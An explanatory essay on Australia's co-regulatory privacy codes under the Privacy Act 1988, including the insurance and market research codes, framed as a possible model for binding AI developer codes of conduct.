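# Industry-enforced privacy codes in Australia as a model for binding AI developer codes of conduct

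## What a co-regulatory privacy code is

A co-regulatory privacy code is a set of rules on handling personal information that an industry writes and a statute makes binding. Australian law has allowed such codes since December 2001. Typically a trade association drafts the rules and the national privacy regulator approves them, after which a company that breaks the code has broken the law. Such codes are an attempt to hold an industry legally to rules it drafted itself, without the state writing every rule.

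Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety promises that they wrote and mostly police themselves. Could a regulator hold them to those promises without taking over the drafting? Australia has 25 years of experience with the same question in its privacy codes.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

In self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, which have no legal force. In co-regulation, an industry writes or administers rules that a statute makes binding and a regulator can enforce. In direct regulation, the state writes the rules itself and punishes those who break them.

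Australian broadcasting is largely co-regulated. Its regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), described the system in *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015). Broadcasters write codes of practice and register them with ACMA. Viewers complain to the station first, then to ACMA if the station's answer is unsatisfactory.

ACMA's paper also describes a possible move to self-regulation. The authority was then reviewing the telecommunications industry's operational codes to see which matters could move into guidelines that the industry alone would administer. A rule moved this way might keep the same wording, but ACMA could no longer act against a company that ignored it.

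Privacy law has a recent example of direct regulation. From 10 December 2026, some organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make, or materially inform, decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. They must also list the kinds of personal information and decisions involved. Trade associations neither draft any part of this rule nor decide who has broken it. According to Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, a policy that lacks prescribed content can attract a penalty of up to A$66,000, even if nobody has complained or been harmed.

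ACMA places all these forms on a continuum and notes that codes of practice can appear at most points along it. The codes differ mainly in how compliance is secured, so readers can learn little from the label "code of conduct" alone. According to ACMA, pure self-regulation is rare because government is usually involved in some way. Officials use the term "quasi-regulation" for rules that a government presses companies to follow but has no formal power to enforce.

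Co-regulation can be weaker or stronger. In the weaker version, a statute enforces a code only against the companies that subscribe to it. In the stronger version, the statute requires an industry to have a code and lets the government impose one if the industry fails to produce it. Australian privacy law now contains a version of each.

### The Privacy Act and its two code regimes

The *Privacy Act 1988* is Australia's national law on personal information. The privacy regulator (the Commissioner) administers it, supported by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). At first the Act applied to business only in limited ways. The Attorney-General's Department's *Information paper on the introduction of the Privacy Amendment (Private Sector) Bill* (2000) listed what the Act then covered: the public sectors of the Commonwealth and the Australian Capital Territory, and private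 organisations that handled tax file numbers or credit files.

Parliament extended the Act to the private sector generally with the *Privacy Amendment (Private Sector) Act 2000*, which took effect on 21 December 2001. The extension exempted most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less, journalism, and most handling of employee records. Covered organisations had to follow ten National Privacy Principles unless they had an approved code of their own.

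That exception was the first code regime, Part IIIAA of the Act. An approved code replaced the statutory principles for the organisations it bound. If a code covered the information in question, a customer could complain that the company had breached the code, but not that it had breached the principles. A code bound only organisations that had consented to it, and it had to include a way for them to leave. A company that left came back under the principles.

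A code that replaced the principles could weaken consumer protection, so the Commissioner could approve one only if it incorporated all the principles or set out obligations that were "overall" at least equivalent to them. In *Scope for co-regulation*, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), a government body that reviews legislation, took the view that the Commissioner could not approve a code that weakened a principle, although the word "overall", read alone, might suggest that a code could be lax on one point and make up for it on another.

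The ALRC's 2008 review nevertheless recommended, in the chapter *Part IIIAA Privacy codes*, that codes operate in addition to the principles and no longer replace them. One reason was consistency, since every approved code created another set of rules that applied to only some companies. The Commissioner's office, which still handled complaints, was also worried that its staff would have to apply different principles to different complaints.

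The ALRC used home rentals to show how an additional code might work. Under a general principle, an estate agent may collect only necessary information. A real estate code could list exactly which details are necessary on a tenancy application. The standard would stay the same, but agents and tenants could look up what it means. The lender GE Money Australia objected that companies would face a "very complex matrix" of overlapping principles, codes, regulations, binding rules and official guidance. The objection has some force, though most commenters supported the proposal.

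Parliament adopted the additive design in Part IIIB, which has governed codes since March 2014. Thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) replaced the old principles and apply whether or not a code exists. According to OAIC's *Guidelines for developing codes*, an APP code must set out how organisations are to apply or comply with one or more of the APPs. It may add duties that do not conflict with the APPs, and it may cover conduct that the Act otherwise exempts, such as the handling of employee records. It cannot reduce anyone's rights under the Act. A breach of a registered code is legally an "interference with the privacy of an individual", as is a breach of the APPs, and the Commissioner can investigate it.

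Part IIIB also provides for a credit reporting code, the CR code. It binds every credit reporting body (a company, often called a credit bureau, that collects people's credit histories) and every credit provider, which mostly means lenders, whether or not they consent. There must always be a CR code in force. The Commissioner can ask an industry body to write it and can write it directly if that body fails to.

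The OAIC's register of codes lists one CR code, now in its 2025 version, and two APP codes. One APP code covers market and social research, and its current version dates from 2021. The other binds government agencies, so it does not show what an industry will do. Any judgement about how industry-written APP codes perform today therefore rests on a single example.

### Why Parliament let industries write codes

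The case for privacy codes in 2000 was that an industry could fit the rules to its own business while consumers kept a minimum level of protection. The government's explanatory memorandum, which the ALRC quotes, described the statutory principles as "the minimum benchmarks or safeguards that must apply across the board". The Commissioner's 2001 guidelines likewise stated that organisations could choose their approach, but that the minimum standards remained enforceable in law.

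Parliament wrote a similar balance into the objects of the 2000 legislation, which include individuals' interest in privacy and Australia's international obligations, but also "the right of business to achieve its objectives efficiently". The Attorney General's Department also expected the scheme to help the information economy grow and to give Australian companies certainty when they traded with the European Union.

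The government seems to have expected companies to introduce codes. When the law passed, Attorney-General Daryl Williams said the 12-month delay before it took effect would give business adequate time to do so or prepare for the new Act, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Privacy Law Passed in Parliament* (2000). Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, also backed a co-regulatory scheme in principle in its submission to the parliamentary inquiry (2000).

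The same objects clause included the aim of "a single comprehensive national scheme", which was in tension from the start with letting each industry replace the national principles with its own text. The 2014 regime resolves this by giving up some flexibility, so an industry can now explain the rules or add to them but can no longer substitute its own. That also removes part of the incentive to write a code, because a company takes on extra obligations without being relieved of any existing ones.

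More general arguments for co-regulation are that industries know their own business best and can handle complaints quickly and cheaply. One danger ACMA lists is regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Co-regulation can also shift the cost of enforcement on to government.

The right form of regulation also depends on how serious the possible harm is. ACMA considers that self-regulation might suit problems of low or moderate public concern, and that direct regulation may be more appropriate where there is a serious risk to public health or safety. *Does digital co-regulation function in children's best interests?*, a policy briefing that draws on an October 2024 discussion among academics and civil society experts, argues that industry-led schemes work best in low-risk settings and that government should regulate large digital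 platforms directly. ACMA also notes that self-regulation can suit a fast-changing field because static rules soon fall behind, so these considerations conflict for an industry that is both dangerous and quick to change.

### Four jobs inside "enforcement"

Enforcing an industry code involves at least four jobs: monitoring whether members comply, deciding complaints from individuals, imposing sanctions on members that break the rules, and going to court if a sanctioned member still refuses to comply. In Australia, different bodies have usually done these jobs.

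| Job | Old regime (Part IIIAA, 2001–2014) | APP codes today | CR code today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The Commissioner, by reviewing a code; codes with their own complaints process also had to produce annual reports | The code administrator, usually a trade association, which reports to the Commissioner | Credit reporting bodies, through contracts with lenders and audits |
| Deciding complaints | The code adjudicator, if the code had one, with review by the Commissioner; otherwise the Commissioner | The company first, then an external dispute resolution scheme or the Commissioner | The company first, then an external dispute resolution scheme or the Commissioner |
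| Imposing sanctions | Whoever decided the complaint, by declaring what the company must do | The Commissioner; a trade association can also discipline its members | The Commissioner; credit reporting bodies also have their rights under contract |
| Going to court | The complainant, or whichever of the Commissioner and the adjudicator made the decision | The Commissioner or the complainant | The Commissioner or the complainant |

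The old regime gave industry its largest role in deciding complaints. A code could appoint an independent adjudicator, and individuals then had to complain to the adjudicator rather than go straight to the Commissioner. The adjudicator could grant the same remedies as the Commissioner, such as declaring that the company must stop the conduct or compensate the complainant. A complainant who disliked the result could ask the Commissioner to review it. These remedies were meant to put things right for one person, not to punish a company or change how it treated everyone else. Only one code, in general insurance, ever set up its own complaints process.

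An adjudicator's ruling created a legal duty, but only a public court could enforce it. If the company did not comply, the complainant or the adjudicator had to go to the Federal Court or the Federal Magistrates Court. Under the 2000 legislation, the court then heard the question afresh. It could read the adjudicator's reasons as evidence but did not have to accept the conclusion.

Under today's APP codes, industry's main job is monitoring. The OAIC guidelines recommend that members report each year to a code administrator on the complaints they have received and their outcomes, and that the administrator then report to the Commissioner. The guidelines also suggest risk-based audits where relevant. The Privacy Act does not specify how anyone should administer a code, and the OAIC advises industries to leave the administrator's own obligations out of the code. A member breaks the law by breaching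 the code, but an administrator generally does not break the law by failing to notice the breach. The Commissioner may, however, respond to missing or worrying reports by reviewing the code, changing it or removing it from the register.

Monitoring has a stronger legal basis under the CR code, because the Act itself imposes the duty. Credit reporting bodies supply credit information to lenders, who are their customers. They must sign contracts that require these lenders to meet particular obligations, and must conduct audits to check that the lenders comply. Under the guidelines, the code should also require credit reporting bodies to show the Commissioner the audit results on request.

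Complaints now follow much the same path under both kinds of code. The company has the first chance to resolve a complaint, which may then go to the Commissioner or to an external dispute resolution scheme, an industry-funded ombudsman that the Commissioner has recognised. Such an ombudsman typically serves a whole sector and hears many kinds of dispute, whereas an adjudicator was set up under the privacy code itself.

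The Commissioner is responsible for legal sanctions. These form most of what regulators call the backstop, the powers available when industry enforcement fails, and some are very new. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced that it had used its powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time. A trade association can discipline or expel a member, but it cannot issue these notices.

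## How an industry code becomes law, and why few have

The Commissioner can enforce an industry's privacy code only after registering it. To have a code registered, an industry has to draft it, consult on it and show that the companies concerned support it. Since 2014, only one industry has done this on its own initiative.

### From draft to registration

An APP code can come from a company, a group of companies or an association representing them. The Commissioner can also ask a particular body to write one if this is in the public interest, for example because an industry has a record of privacy breaches or because companies are unsure how the APPs apply to a new technology. Under the OAIC guidelines, the request must be public and must give the developer at least 120 days to comply. The developer can refuse, in which case the Commissioner can write the code instead. In a 2013 submission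 on the draft guidelines, the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, noted that the Act did not require the developer to respond at all.

Under section 26C of the *Privacy Act 1988*, an APP code must explain how companies are to apply one or more of the APPs, name the organisations it binds or give a way to identify them, and state when it will be in force. The developer can limit the code to one type of information, activity, industry or technology. The code can also include procedures for handling complaints inside each company. The OAIC does not want codes that merely repeat the APPs.

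The developer must then publish a draft, invite public comments for at least 28 days and consider the submissions. Under the guidelines, it cannot treat silence from the affected companies as agreement. Its application to the Commissioner must include the submissions, a list of the changes it made, any unresolved issues and its reasons for rejecting suggestions. It must also show that it represents the organisations the code would bind, which it can do through the same consultation. This gives some protection to association members who might otherwise be bound by rules that only a few members wanted.

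The Cyberspace Law and Policy Centre, a research centre at the University of New South Wales, told the ALRC that in its experience code developers had not consulted adequately under the old regime. The law already required the Commissioner to be satisfied that the public had been given an adequate chance to comment, so the problem seems to have been how developers and the Commissioner applied the requirement.

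The Commissioner may refuse to register a code even if it meets the formal requirements. The guidelines list matters the Commissioner may consider, including whether another law already covers the subject, whether the additional duties are appropriate, what the community expects and who will administer the code. OAIC staff can advise on drafts, but their advice does not bind the Commissioner. If the Commissioner rejects a code, the code's developer must be given reasons and can ask a tribunal to review the decision. The guidelines still name the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced in October 2024.

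A code comes into force when it enters the Codes Register, or on a later date stated in the code. It is then a legislative instrument, a law made under powers that Parliament has delegated, and either house of Parliament can disallow it. Codes under the old regime were also legislative instruments, but Parliament could not disallow them.

Market and social research is the only industry that has gone through this process voluntarily. Its trade association, then called the Association of Market and Social Research Organisations (AMSRO), did about a year of work, according to the application to register its *Privacy (Market and Social Research) Code 2014* (2014). AMSRO hired Nigel Waters, a privacy consultant and Australian Privacy Foundation board member, to write the code with its board and privacy committee. Consultation lasted six weeks and drew two submissions, one from a consumer health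 group and one from the researchers' professional society. AMSRO also produced a compliance manual and template privacy statements, and ran training webinars for its members.

AMSRO applied on 11 September 2014 and the Commissioner registered the code on 28 November. In *Decision and reasons for decision of Australian Privacy Commissioner, Timothy Pilgrim*, Pilgrim (2014) listed the legal requirements he had taken into account but did not explain how the code met them, so outsiders cannot tell from his reasons how closely he examined it.

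### The floor rule

A code can add to the duties in the APPs but cannot remove any. The market research code, for example, requires members to use the information they collect only for research.

If a code covers a practice that Parliament exempted, the Act applies to that practice as though the exemption did not exist. Only industry can choose to cover an exempt practice. The Commissioner cannot require it when requesting a code, or include exempt practices in a code the Commissioner writes.

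The floor rule follows Recommendation 48-1 of the ALRC's 2008 report, which proposed that codes add to the statutory principles instead of replacing them. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a legal advocacy group, said a common base would stop codes from undermining the principles. The Department of Human Services expected a common base to help small businesses, which had few resources to work out which rules applied to them.

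Parliament adopted the recommendation in amendments it passed in November 2012. The amendments changed the purpose of the market research industry's code. AMSRO (2014) explained that the earlier code had replaced the statutory privacy principles with a separate set for research, whereas the new code set out how the APPs applied to research.

Parliament also went further than the ALRC had advised by letting the Commissioner write codes under the 2012 amendments. In *Binding codes*, the ALRC declined to recommend that the Commissioner be able to impose a code on an unwilling industry, because it feared several overlapping layers of regulation. It preferred to let a minister prescribe mandatory industry codes through regulations, which could depart from the principles. The charity Anglicare Tasmania had argued for giving the Commissioner the power, and its reason is hard to answer. It said that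 an industry that was failing to comply with the Privacy Act was unlikely to volunteer for a code.

### Whom a code binds

A code can list the companies it binds or describe them as a group, such as all members of an association. The OAIC guidelines suggest describing the group if there are many companies or if membership changes often. The code administrator should then keep an up-to-date list online. A small business that the Privacy Act does not cover must opt in to the Act before a code can bind it.

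The 2014 market research code bound all full and associate members of AMSRO that the Privacy Act covered, and they did not have to sign up separately. A company that left the association remained liable for any breach it had committed as a member, but the code did not apply to what it did afterwards.

The Biometrics Institute is an association for companies and agencies that identify people by features such as fingerprints or faces. Its code (2006) bound only members that signed an "Agreement to Comply". According to the Australian Privacy Foundation's *The Biometrics Institute Privacy Code should be de-registered* (2009), only five of the institute's 106 members had signed after three years. AMSRO, by comparison, had more than 100 members in 2014 and said that they accounted for 75% of employment in its industry.

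It probably matters a good deal whether a code binds only the companies that sign up to it or every company that stays in the association, though the two industries differ in other ways that also explain part of the gap. Neither method binds companies outside the association. They must still follow the APPs if the Act covers them, but they can ignore the industry's additional rules.

### What became of the codes

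The Commissioner approved four industry codes under the old regime. At least two more industries applied.

| Industry | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General insurance | Approval in April 2002 | Revocation on 30 April 2006 |
| Queensland clubs | Approval on 7 August 2002 | Varied in April 2009; not on today's register |
| Market and social research | In force from 1 September 2003 | Replaced in 2014 and again in 2021; still in force |
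| Biometrics | Approval on 19 July 2006 | Revocation from 17 April 2012 |
| Casinos | Draft open for comment in May 2003 | Application still pending in April 2008; not on today's register |
| Internet businesses | Application pending by May 2006 | Still pending in April 2008; not on today's register |

Market research is the only one of these industries with a code in the OAIC's *Privacy codes register*. The code's current version is the *Privacy (Market and Social Research) Code 2021* (2021) from AMSRO, now the Australian Data and Insights Association. The insurers gave up their code after a review found that it cost too much for the few complaints it attracted.

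It is unclear how the clubs code ended. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Queensland Club Industry Privacy Code* (2002) gives the date of approval, and the Commissioner approved changes to the code in 2009. The register's entry for those changes, *Approval to vary the Queensland Club Industry Privacy Code* (2009), gives a repeal date of 17 October 2014. But the register shows that the instrument revoking the biometrics code ceased to be in force at the same time, though it had taken effect two years earlier. Officials were therefore probably clearing out old instruments, so the repeal date is weak evidence of how the clubs code ended.

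The biometrics code lasted almost six years with hardly any participants. Its terms were stricter than the statute's. According to the ALRC's *Privacy rules, codes and guidelines*, it added principles on protection, control and accountability. But it had only five signatories in 2009. Three were small vendors, and two were consultancies, which the Australian Privacy Foundation thought would not handle personal information at all. Large members of the institute, such as IBM and Unisys, had not signed. The institute still publicised the Commissioner's approval and entered the code for privacy awards.

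The foundation was campaigning against the code, but other evidence supports its figures. The consultancy Galexia, in *Consumer Protection in the Communications Industry* (2008), had counted four signatories a year earlier. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2010), the OAIC's predecessor, also accepted in its reply to the foundation that numbers were low. It expressed disappointment but said that each organisation was free to decide whether to join.

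The Commissioner could have revoked the code without a request, but acted only after the Biometrics Institute asked in January 2012. The OAIC's *Explanatory Statement Revocation of the Biometrics Institute Privacy Code* (2012) gave low subscription as a reason and concluded that the code did not adequately meet its objectives. By then, more than two years had passed since the Australian Privacy Foundation's first formal request. The foundation's *Revocation of the Biometrics Institute Privacy Code* (2012) asked the regulator to take a more active role in checking how much of an industry a code covers. The current guidelines allow the Commissioner to remove a code that is ineffective or has no members left, but they do not set a minimum level of coverage.

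### Why so few industries took part

In February 2007 the Commissioner's office told the ALRC that the code provisions "have not been highly successful in their current form". It cited low take-up and the loss of the only code with its own complaints process.

The shortage of codes also made the rest of the Act work less well. Irene Graham of Electronic Frontiers Australia told a Senate inquiry that the statutory principles were so general because lawmakers had expected industries to fill in the details. The Parliament of Australia's *Private sector provisions*, the inquiry's chapter on business, records her complaint that "virtually no industry codes" had followed. People had to argue about what a principle meant for a particular disclosure of information.

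Cost is part of the explanation. An industry has to draft a code and consult on it, then pay for administration, annual reports and regular independent reviews. Critics told the ALRC that the process used a lot of resources for little identifiable benefit. In a 2005 review, the Commissioner's office had recommended that it consider simplifying its own guidelines on codes.

Yet industries were willing to write codes outside the Privacy Act. Caslon Analytics' *industry codes and practice*, a survey last updated in 2006, lists codes from industries including direct marketing, banking, credit unions and telecommunications. The direct marketing code included data protection principles based on the statutory ones. The industry's trade association could write rules in the industry's language and apply them to members without seeking the Commissioner's approval, and a breach of those rules was not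 automatically a breach of the Privacy Act. So the cost of writing a code was evidently not the only obstacle to writing one under the Act.

Slow approval is a weaker explanation. The Australian Privacy Foundation commented on the casino association's draft in May 2003, in *Australian Casino Association Privacy Code* (2003), and the Commissioner was still considering the application five years later. The internet industry also waited for years. But the insurers had approval within about four months of the Act's extension to business, and AMSRO waited eleven weeks in 2014. Delay may have discouraged applicants who saw what happened to the casinos, but it does not explain why other industries have not followed AMSRO since.

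The best explanation is that a code offered most companies very little. The Act applied whether or not they had one, and a code could not relax it. According to Caslon Analytics, Waters, who later wrote the market research code, questioned early on whether many industries would find codes worthwhile. The only advantage he saw was being able to put the principles in industry-specific language. Galexia said most industries could easily comply with the principles. Companies could still face review by the Commissioner even if their code had its own adjudicator.

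The additive design reduced the benefit further. In a 2013 submission, the Australian Privacy Foundation predicted little demand from industry, and the small number of codes on the register confirms this. Waters was the contact for that submission too.

Some applicants did hope for a commercial return. The Internet Industry Association planned to let companies that signed its code display a seal on their websites, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Its draft also protected people regardless of where they lived. The Australian Privacy Foundation welcomed this as an attempt to fix a gap that the European Union saw as an obstacle to recognising Australia's privacy law as adequate, but doubted that it would work because the Commissioner could not handle some complaints from foreigners. Protections that go beyond the statute are worth less if the regulator has no power to act on them.

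Regulators' concern about fragmentation was a good reason to redesign the scheme, but fragmentation explains little of the low take-up. The ALRC gave the example of a health service whose use of biometrics fell under the biometrics code while its other activities did not. But only three codes were in force in 2008, so companies had little fragmentation of this kind to fear. The additive design then removed most of the problem, and applications still did not rise sharply.

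Market researchers had more reason than most to want a code. AMSRO and the industry's professional society told the ALRC that it was not always obvious how the principles applied to research. They said a code gave companies certainty, reduced the risk of a legal challenge and let an industry "raise the bar". The Commissioner considered the standards in their first code higher than the statute's in some respects, including what researchers had to tell participants about the use of their information.

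The industry also depends on strangers agreeing to answer questions, so a reputation for privacy is probably unusually valuable to it. By 2014 AMSRO had run a code for a decade, and it had a privacy committee and members who were used to the rules. An industry with no existing code would have had more work to do, for a less certain benefit.

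## Complaints decided by an industry adjudicator: the insurance privacy code

General insurance, which includes home and car insurance, was the only industry whose code took privacy complaints away from the Commissioner. Between April 2002 and early 2006, a customer who thought a participating insurer had misused personal information complained first to the insurer and then to an adjudicator inside the industry's disputes body. The adjudicator received five complaints in roughly three years.

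### The voluntary scheme of 1998

The code grew out of a self-regulatory scheme that the Insurance Council of Australia, the industry's trade association, launched in August 1998. The Privacy Act did not then cover most of what insurers did with customers' data. Mason (2000), the council's chief executive, explained its reasoning in *E-commerce and privacy in the insurance industry*. The council had realised that privacy laws were inevitable and wanted to pre-empt legislators, who it thought were unlikely to write a general law that suited insurers. Mason said this was not the main motive, and pointed to the amount of personal data the industry held, with more than 37 million policies in force and more than 3 million claims a year.

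The scheme's rules, the Insurance Council of Australia's *General insurance information privacy principles* (1998), were almost a copy of voluntary principles the Commissioner had issued that February. The council dropped only the principle on anonymity, arguing that insurers cannot do business with anonymous customers. The scheme did not cover workers' compensation or compulsory motor injury insurance, where state and territory laws already governed the use of personal information.

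The council already had a body that could hear complaints, Insurance Enquiries and Complaints (IEC), which had dealt with disputes over rejected claims for about ten years. Its board represented both insurers and consumers under an independent chair. IEC then set up a Privacy Compliance Committee with an independent chair, an industry representative and a consumer representative. One of the three was Nigel Waters, who later wrote the market research code.

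Customers complained to the insurer first, at no charge. If still unhappy, they could go to the committee, whose decision the insurer had agreed in advance to accept. The committee could also act against an insurer that had committed a material breach and had not taken reasonable steps to stop it happening again. After giving at least 20 business days' notice, it could set a timetable for fixing the problem or require a compliance audit. The strongest penalty was being named in the annual report, which only IEC's board could decide to do. The principles guaranteed customers no specific redress, although the council said publicly that the committee could require compensation where appropriate.

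If an insurer defied a sanction, IEC could report the insurer to the Commissioner, who had little legal power over insurers at that time. Mason did not foresee any need for punitive action. He said insurers had had a reputation for complete discretion since the 17th century.

### The adjudicator's legal powers

The Commissioner approved the General Insurance Information Privacy Code on 17 April 2002. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory framework*, the insurers adapted it from their 1998 principles to meet the new legal requirements. Insurance News' *Insurers' Privacy Code gets the first official nod* reported that IEC's privacy compliance committee stayed in charge. The committee seems to have served as the adjudicator. The main change was that its decisions now had statutory backing.

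Section 18BB of the *Privacy Act 1988* set conditions for approving a code that gave complaints to an adjudicator:

- The code had to oblige companies to cooperate with the adjudicator.
- The complaints process had to meet standards set by regulation, as well as any guidelines from the Commissioner.
- The adjudicator had to take account of the same competing interests as the Commissioner.
- An annual report had to give the number and nature of complaints and summarise each finished case, including its outcome. Anyone could ask for a copy.

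One set of comments on the Office of the Federal Privacy Commissioner's *Draft Code Development Guidelines* (2001) called 60 days "far too long" to wait for a response to a complaint and proposed a maximum of 30 days.

Customers could not normally take these complaints straight to the Commissioner, but the adjudicator could refer them, and had to refer any that concerned work under a federal government contract. The Commissioner could also investigate an insurer without a complaint, inspect the adjudicator's records and interview the adjudicator.

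The adjudicator could award compensation for hurt feelings and humiliation as well as financial loss. Section 55 required the insurer to follow declarations about its conduct and about putting the harm right, but it did not mention compensation. If an insurer refused to pay, the customer apparently had to go to court for the money.

Anyone "aggrieved" by the adjudicator's decision could ask the Commissioner to review it, and that word seems broad enough to include the insurer. The Commissioner would treat the complaint as if the customer had originally brought it to the Commissioner. The adjudicator's decision stayed in effect unless the Commissioner made a new one.

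If the case reached a federal court, the court heard it afresh, and the adjudicator could supply a certificate setting out findings of fact. The court would take those facts as established unless other evidence contradicted them, but the certificate could not be used to prove that they amounted to a breach.

The insurer, the adjudicator, the Commissioner and a court could therefore each hear the same complaint in turn. Galexia thought the possibility of appeal to the Commissioner was one reason industries saw codes as poor value. But the appeal protected customers, because an industry scheme had made the original decision.

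### The 2005 review and the end of the code

In 2005 the Insurance Council commissioned an independent review from Wendy Machin, a consultant and former New South Wales consumer affairs minister. According to Insurance News' *ICA to review Privacy Code*, the terms of reference were mostly about quality. Machin was to examine whether the code met the prescribed standards, whether consumers were happy with the complaint arrangements, and whether the process was "just and reasonable" and gave people equitable access.

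The review's main findings are available in a summary by Caslon Analytics. Twenty-four organisations had signed up to the code. The adjudicator had received five complaints since 2002, which cost A$65,330 each, or about A$327,000 in total. The Commissioner, meanwhile, had reported 82 complaints about the insurance industry. Machin concluded that the code was not worth continuing because of its cost, the small number of complaints and the level of industry take-up.

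The two complaint counts, 82 to the Commissioner and five under the code, are hard to compare because they almost certainly cover different firms. The law barred customers of the 24 participants from complaining directly to the Commissioner about anything within the code, so most of the 82 complaints must have concerned other insurers or conduct the code did not cover. "The insurance industry" may also include life and health insurers, which sell products outside a general insurance code. Caslon Analytics does not give the years for the 82 complaints, so the two counts may also cover different periods.

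The Insurance Council then asked the Commissioner to revoke the code. Curtis (2006) did so in *Revocation of the General Insurance Information Privacy Code*, an instrument dated 31 January 2006 that took effect on 30 April. The instrument gives no reasons, so Machin's conclusion is the best available evidence of why the code ended. Although the code ran until 30 April, complaints made after 31 January went to the Commissioner's office instead of the adjudicator, according to Insurance News' *Privacy Code revoked*. Curtis said customers would lose no protection, because insurers still had to comply with the Privacy Act.

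### Why there were only five complaints

Insurers may have handled personal information well, and there is some evidence for this from before the code. The Australian Law Reform Commission's chapter cites a 1996 finding by the Commissioner that improper handling of information did not appear to be a major source of complaints about life insurers. The complaints service for life insurance later estimated that it saw only two or three cases a year with a privacy element. But this evidence is about life insurers and, like the figure it might help to explain, it is based on complaints, which people can make only about misuse they discover.

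Some misuse is easy to discover. Mondaq's *Through the looking glass notes on privacy* describes an insurer that, trying to find out who had been driving a customer's car, contacted a relative with similar initials and disclosed the customer's policy details. The Commissioner found that the statutory principles did not allow this. Customers are much less likely to notice an error in a claims database. Waters and another privacy specialist, Roger Clarke, later studied general insurers' data practices for the consumer legal centre Financial Rights and had consumers request their own records. The centre's *Insurers are failing consumers with shoddy data practices* reports that insurers could be relying on wrong or misleading claims histories when they set premiums and assess claims. The study shows how a low complaint count could coexist with poor practice, but not how the code's 24 participants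 behaved, since it came after the code had ended and a consumer group paid for it.

The regulator's own evidence is also inconclusive. *Getting in on the Act*, the Commissioner's 2005 review of privacy law for private companies, concluded that the law's provisions "work well on balance". The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Commentary on Getting in on the Act* (2005) replied that the review had not measured whether people's privacy had improved since 2001. The foundation also argued that codes in general added little value and dispersed accountability.

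It is plausible that the public didn't know about the scheme, though there is little direct evidence. The life insurance service's description of its cases suggests a related explanation. Its privacy complaints were usually part of a dispute over a claim, for example when a customer objected to an insurer looking through old medical records. A general insurance customer in the same position would probably have complained about the rejected claim, and IEC may never have recorded a privacy complaint.

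Low coverage must have reduced the number of complaints somewhat. Around 88 insurers had signed a different industry agreement, according to a study on the website of the Australian Treasury (2019) written while the 1998 principles were still in use. The 24 insurers covered by the privacy code were therefore probably a minority of the industry, though they could have held a large share of the market if they included the biggest insurers. But low coverage cannot fully explain the numbers. At 3 million claims a year, even a tenth of the industry's business would have produced about 900,000 claims in three years, and at most five of the customers involved took a privacy complaint to the adjudicator.

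The scheme cost about A$65,400 per complaint, mainly because it received only five. An adjudication scheme has to be maintained, and to report every year, even if nobody uses it. If the adjudicator had also received all 82 of the Commissioner's complaints without spending any more, the average would have fallen to about A$3,750. Split equally among the 24 participants, the total bill of A$327,000 would have come to about A$4,500 each per year, which is not much for an insurance company. But insurers had little reason to keep paying even that when the Commissioner would hear the same complaints anyway.

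### What replaced the adjudicator

For eight years after the insurers left, the law still allowed industries to appoint adjudicators, but none of the remaining codes had one. In 2007 the Commissioner's office told the ALRC that codes had not made it significantly more efficient, because it still handled the complaints.

Parliament removed the option of an industry adjudicator through Schedule 3 of the *Privacy Amendment (Enhancing Privacy Protection) Act 2012*. Under the guidelines of the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, a code's complaint provisions can now cover only internal handling and reporting to the Commissioner. An industry can still use its code to require faster responses or better records, but it can no longer use the code to prevent people from complaining directly to the Commissioner.

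For insurance, the external dispute resolution scheme is the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA). It offers consumers and small businesses free dispute resolution across financial services, according to *General insurance code of practice*, AFCA's page on the insurers' separate service code. A customer who is unhappy about both a rejected claim and the insurer's use of medical records can take both complaints to AFCA. A general ombudsman also avoids much of the cost problem that ended the insurance code, because it still has banking and insurance disputes to handle when there are few privacy complaints.

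IEC was a general disputes body too, so the insurers' scheme already had part of this advantage. But the old law required a separate adjudication process and annual report for the privacy code, and those costs remained however few people complained.

A complainant can still go to the Commissioner after using the external scheme. According to the OAIC's *Privacy complaint handling process*, the Commissioner may make preliminary inquiries, investigate, attempt conciliation and make a formal determination.

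South Africa's data protection statute, which ICT Policy Africa reproduces, has a rule very close to the old Australian one. An adjudicator's decision under an industry code stands unless the regulator makes its own decision or decides otherwise. Complainants must pay a fee to challenge the adjudicator's decision, which makes it more likely to be final.

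## Discipline by a trade association: the market research privacy code

The Commissioner has always decided complaints under the market researchers' code, whereas the insurers set up their own adjudicator. The researchers' trade association, the Australian Data and Insights Association (ADIA), monitors its members and can suspend or expel them. It was called AMSRO when it wrote the current code. It has had a privacy code since 2003, apart from a gap of about eight months in 2014. The disciplinary rules are fairly clear on paper, but there is very little public evidence of how the association has used them.

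### Whom the code binds and what it adds

The 2021 text from AMSRO requires every member, whatever its size or turnover, to subscribe to the code as a condition of membership, and does not let outsiders subscribe. OAIC's *Privacy (Market and Social Research) Code 2020 Explanatory Statement* (2020) explains that this is because the association has power to monitor and discipline only its own members.

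The code's legal reach is slightly narrower because it excludes small members that the Privacy Act does not cover. These members have promised the association to follow the code, but the Commissioner could not enforce that promise. The code does not expressly require them to opt in to the Act, though ADIA's membership rules may.

Most of the code restates the APPs in researchers' language. It also adds several duties:

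- Researchers must tell people where they got the sample (a customer list or the electoral roll, for example) and who commissioned the study, at the latest by the end of the interview.
- They cannot use research information for direct marketing, which the APPs allow under certain conditions.
- They generally need people's consent before giving a client answers that could identify them.
- They can keep identifying details only while the research requires them and must, if practicable, store contact details separately from answers.
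- They must delete or de-identify a person's information on request.

Some of these duties have wide exceptions. A researcher can withhold the client's name if there are "genuine research concerns", meaning valid reasons to expect that disclosure would defeat the purpose of the study. The researcher and the client decide whether such concerns exist, although their grounds must be reasonable.

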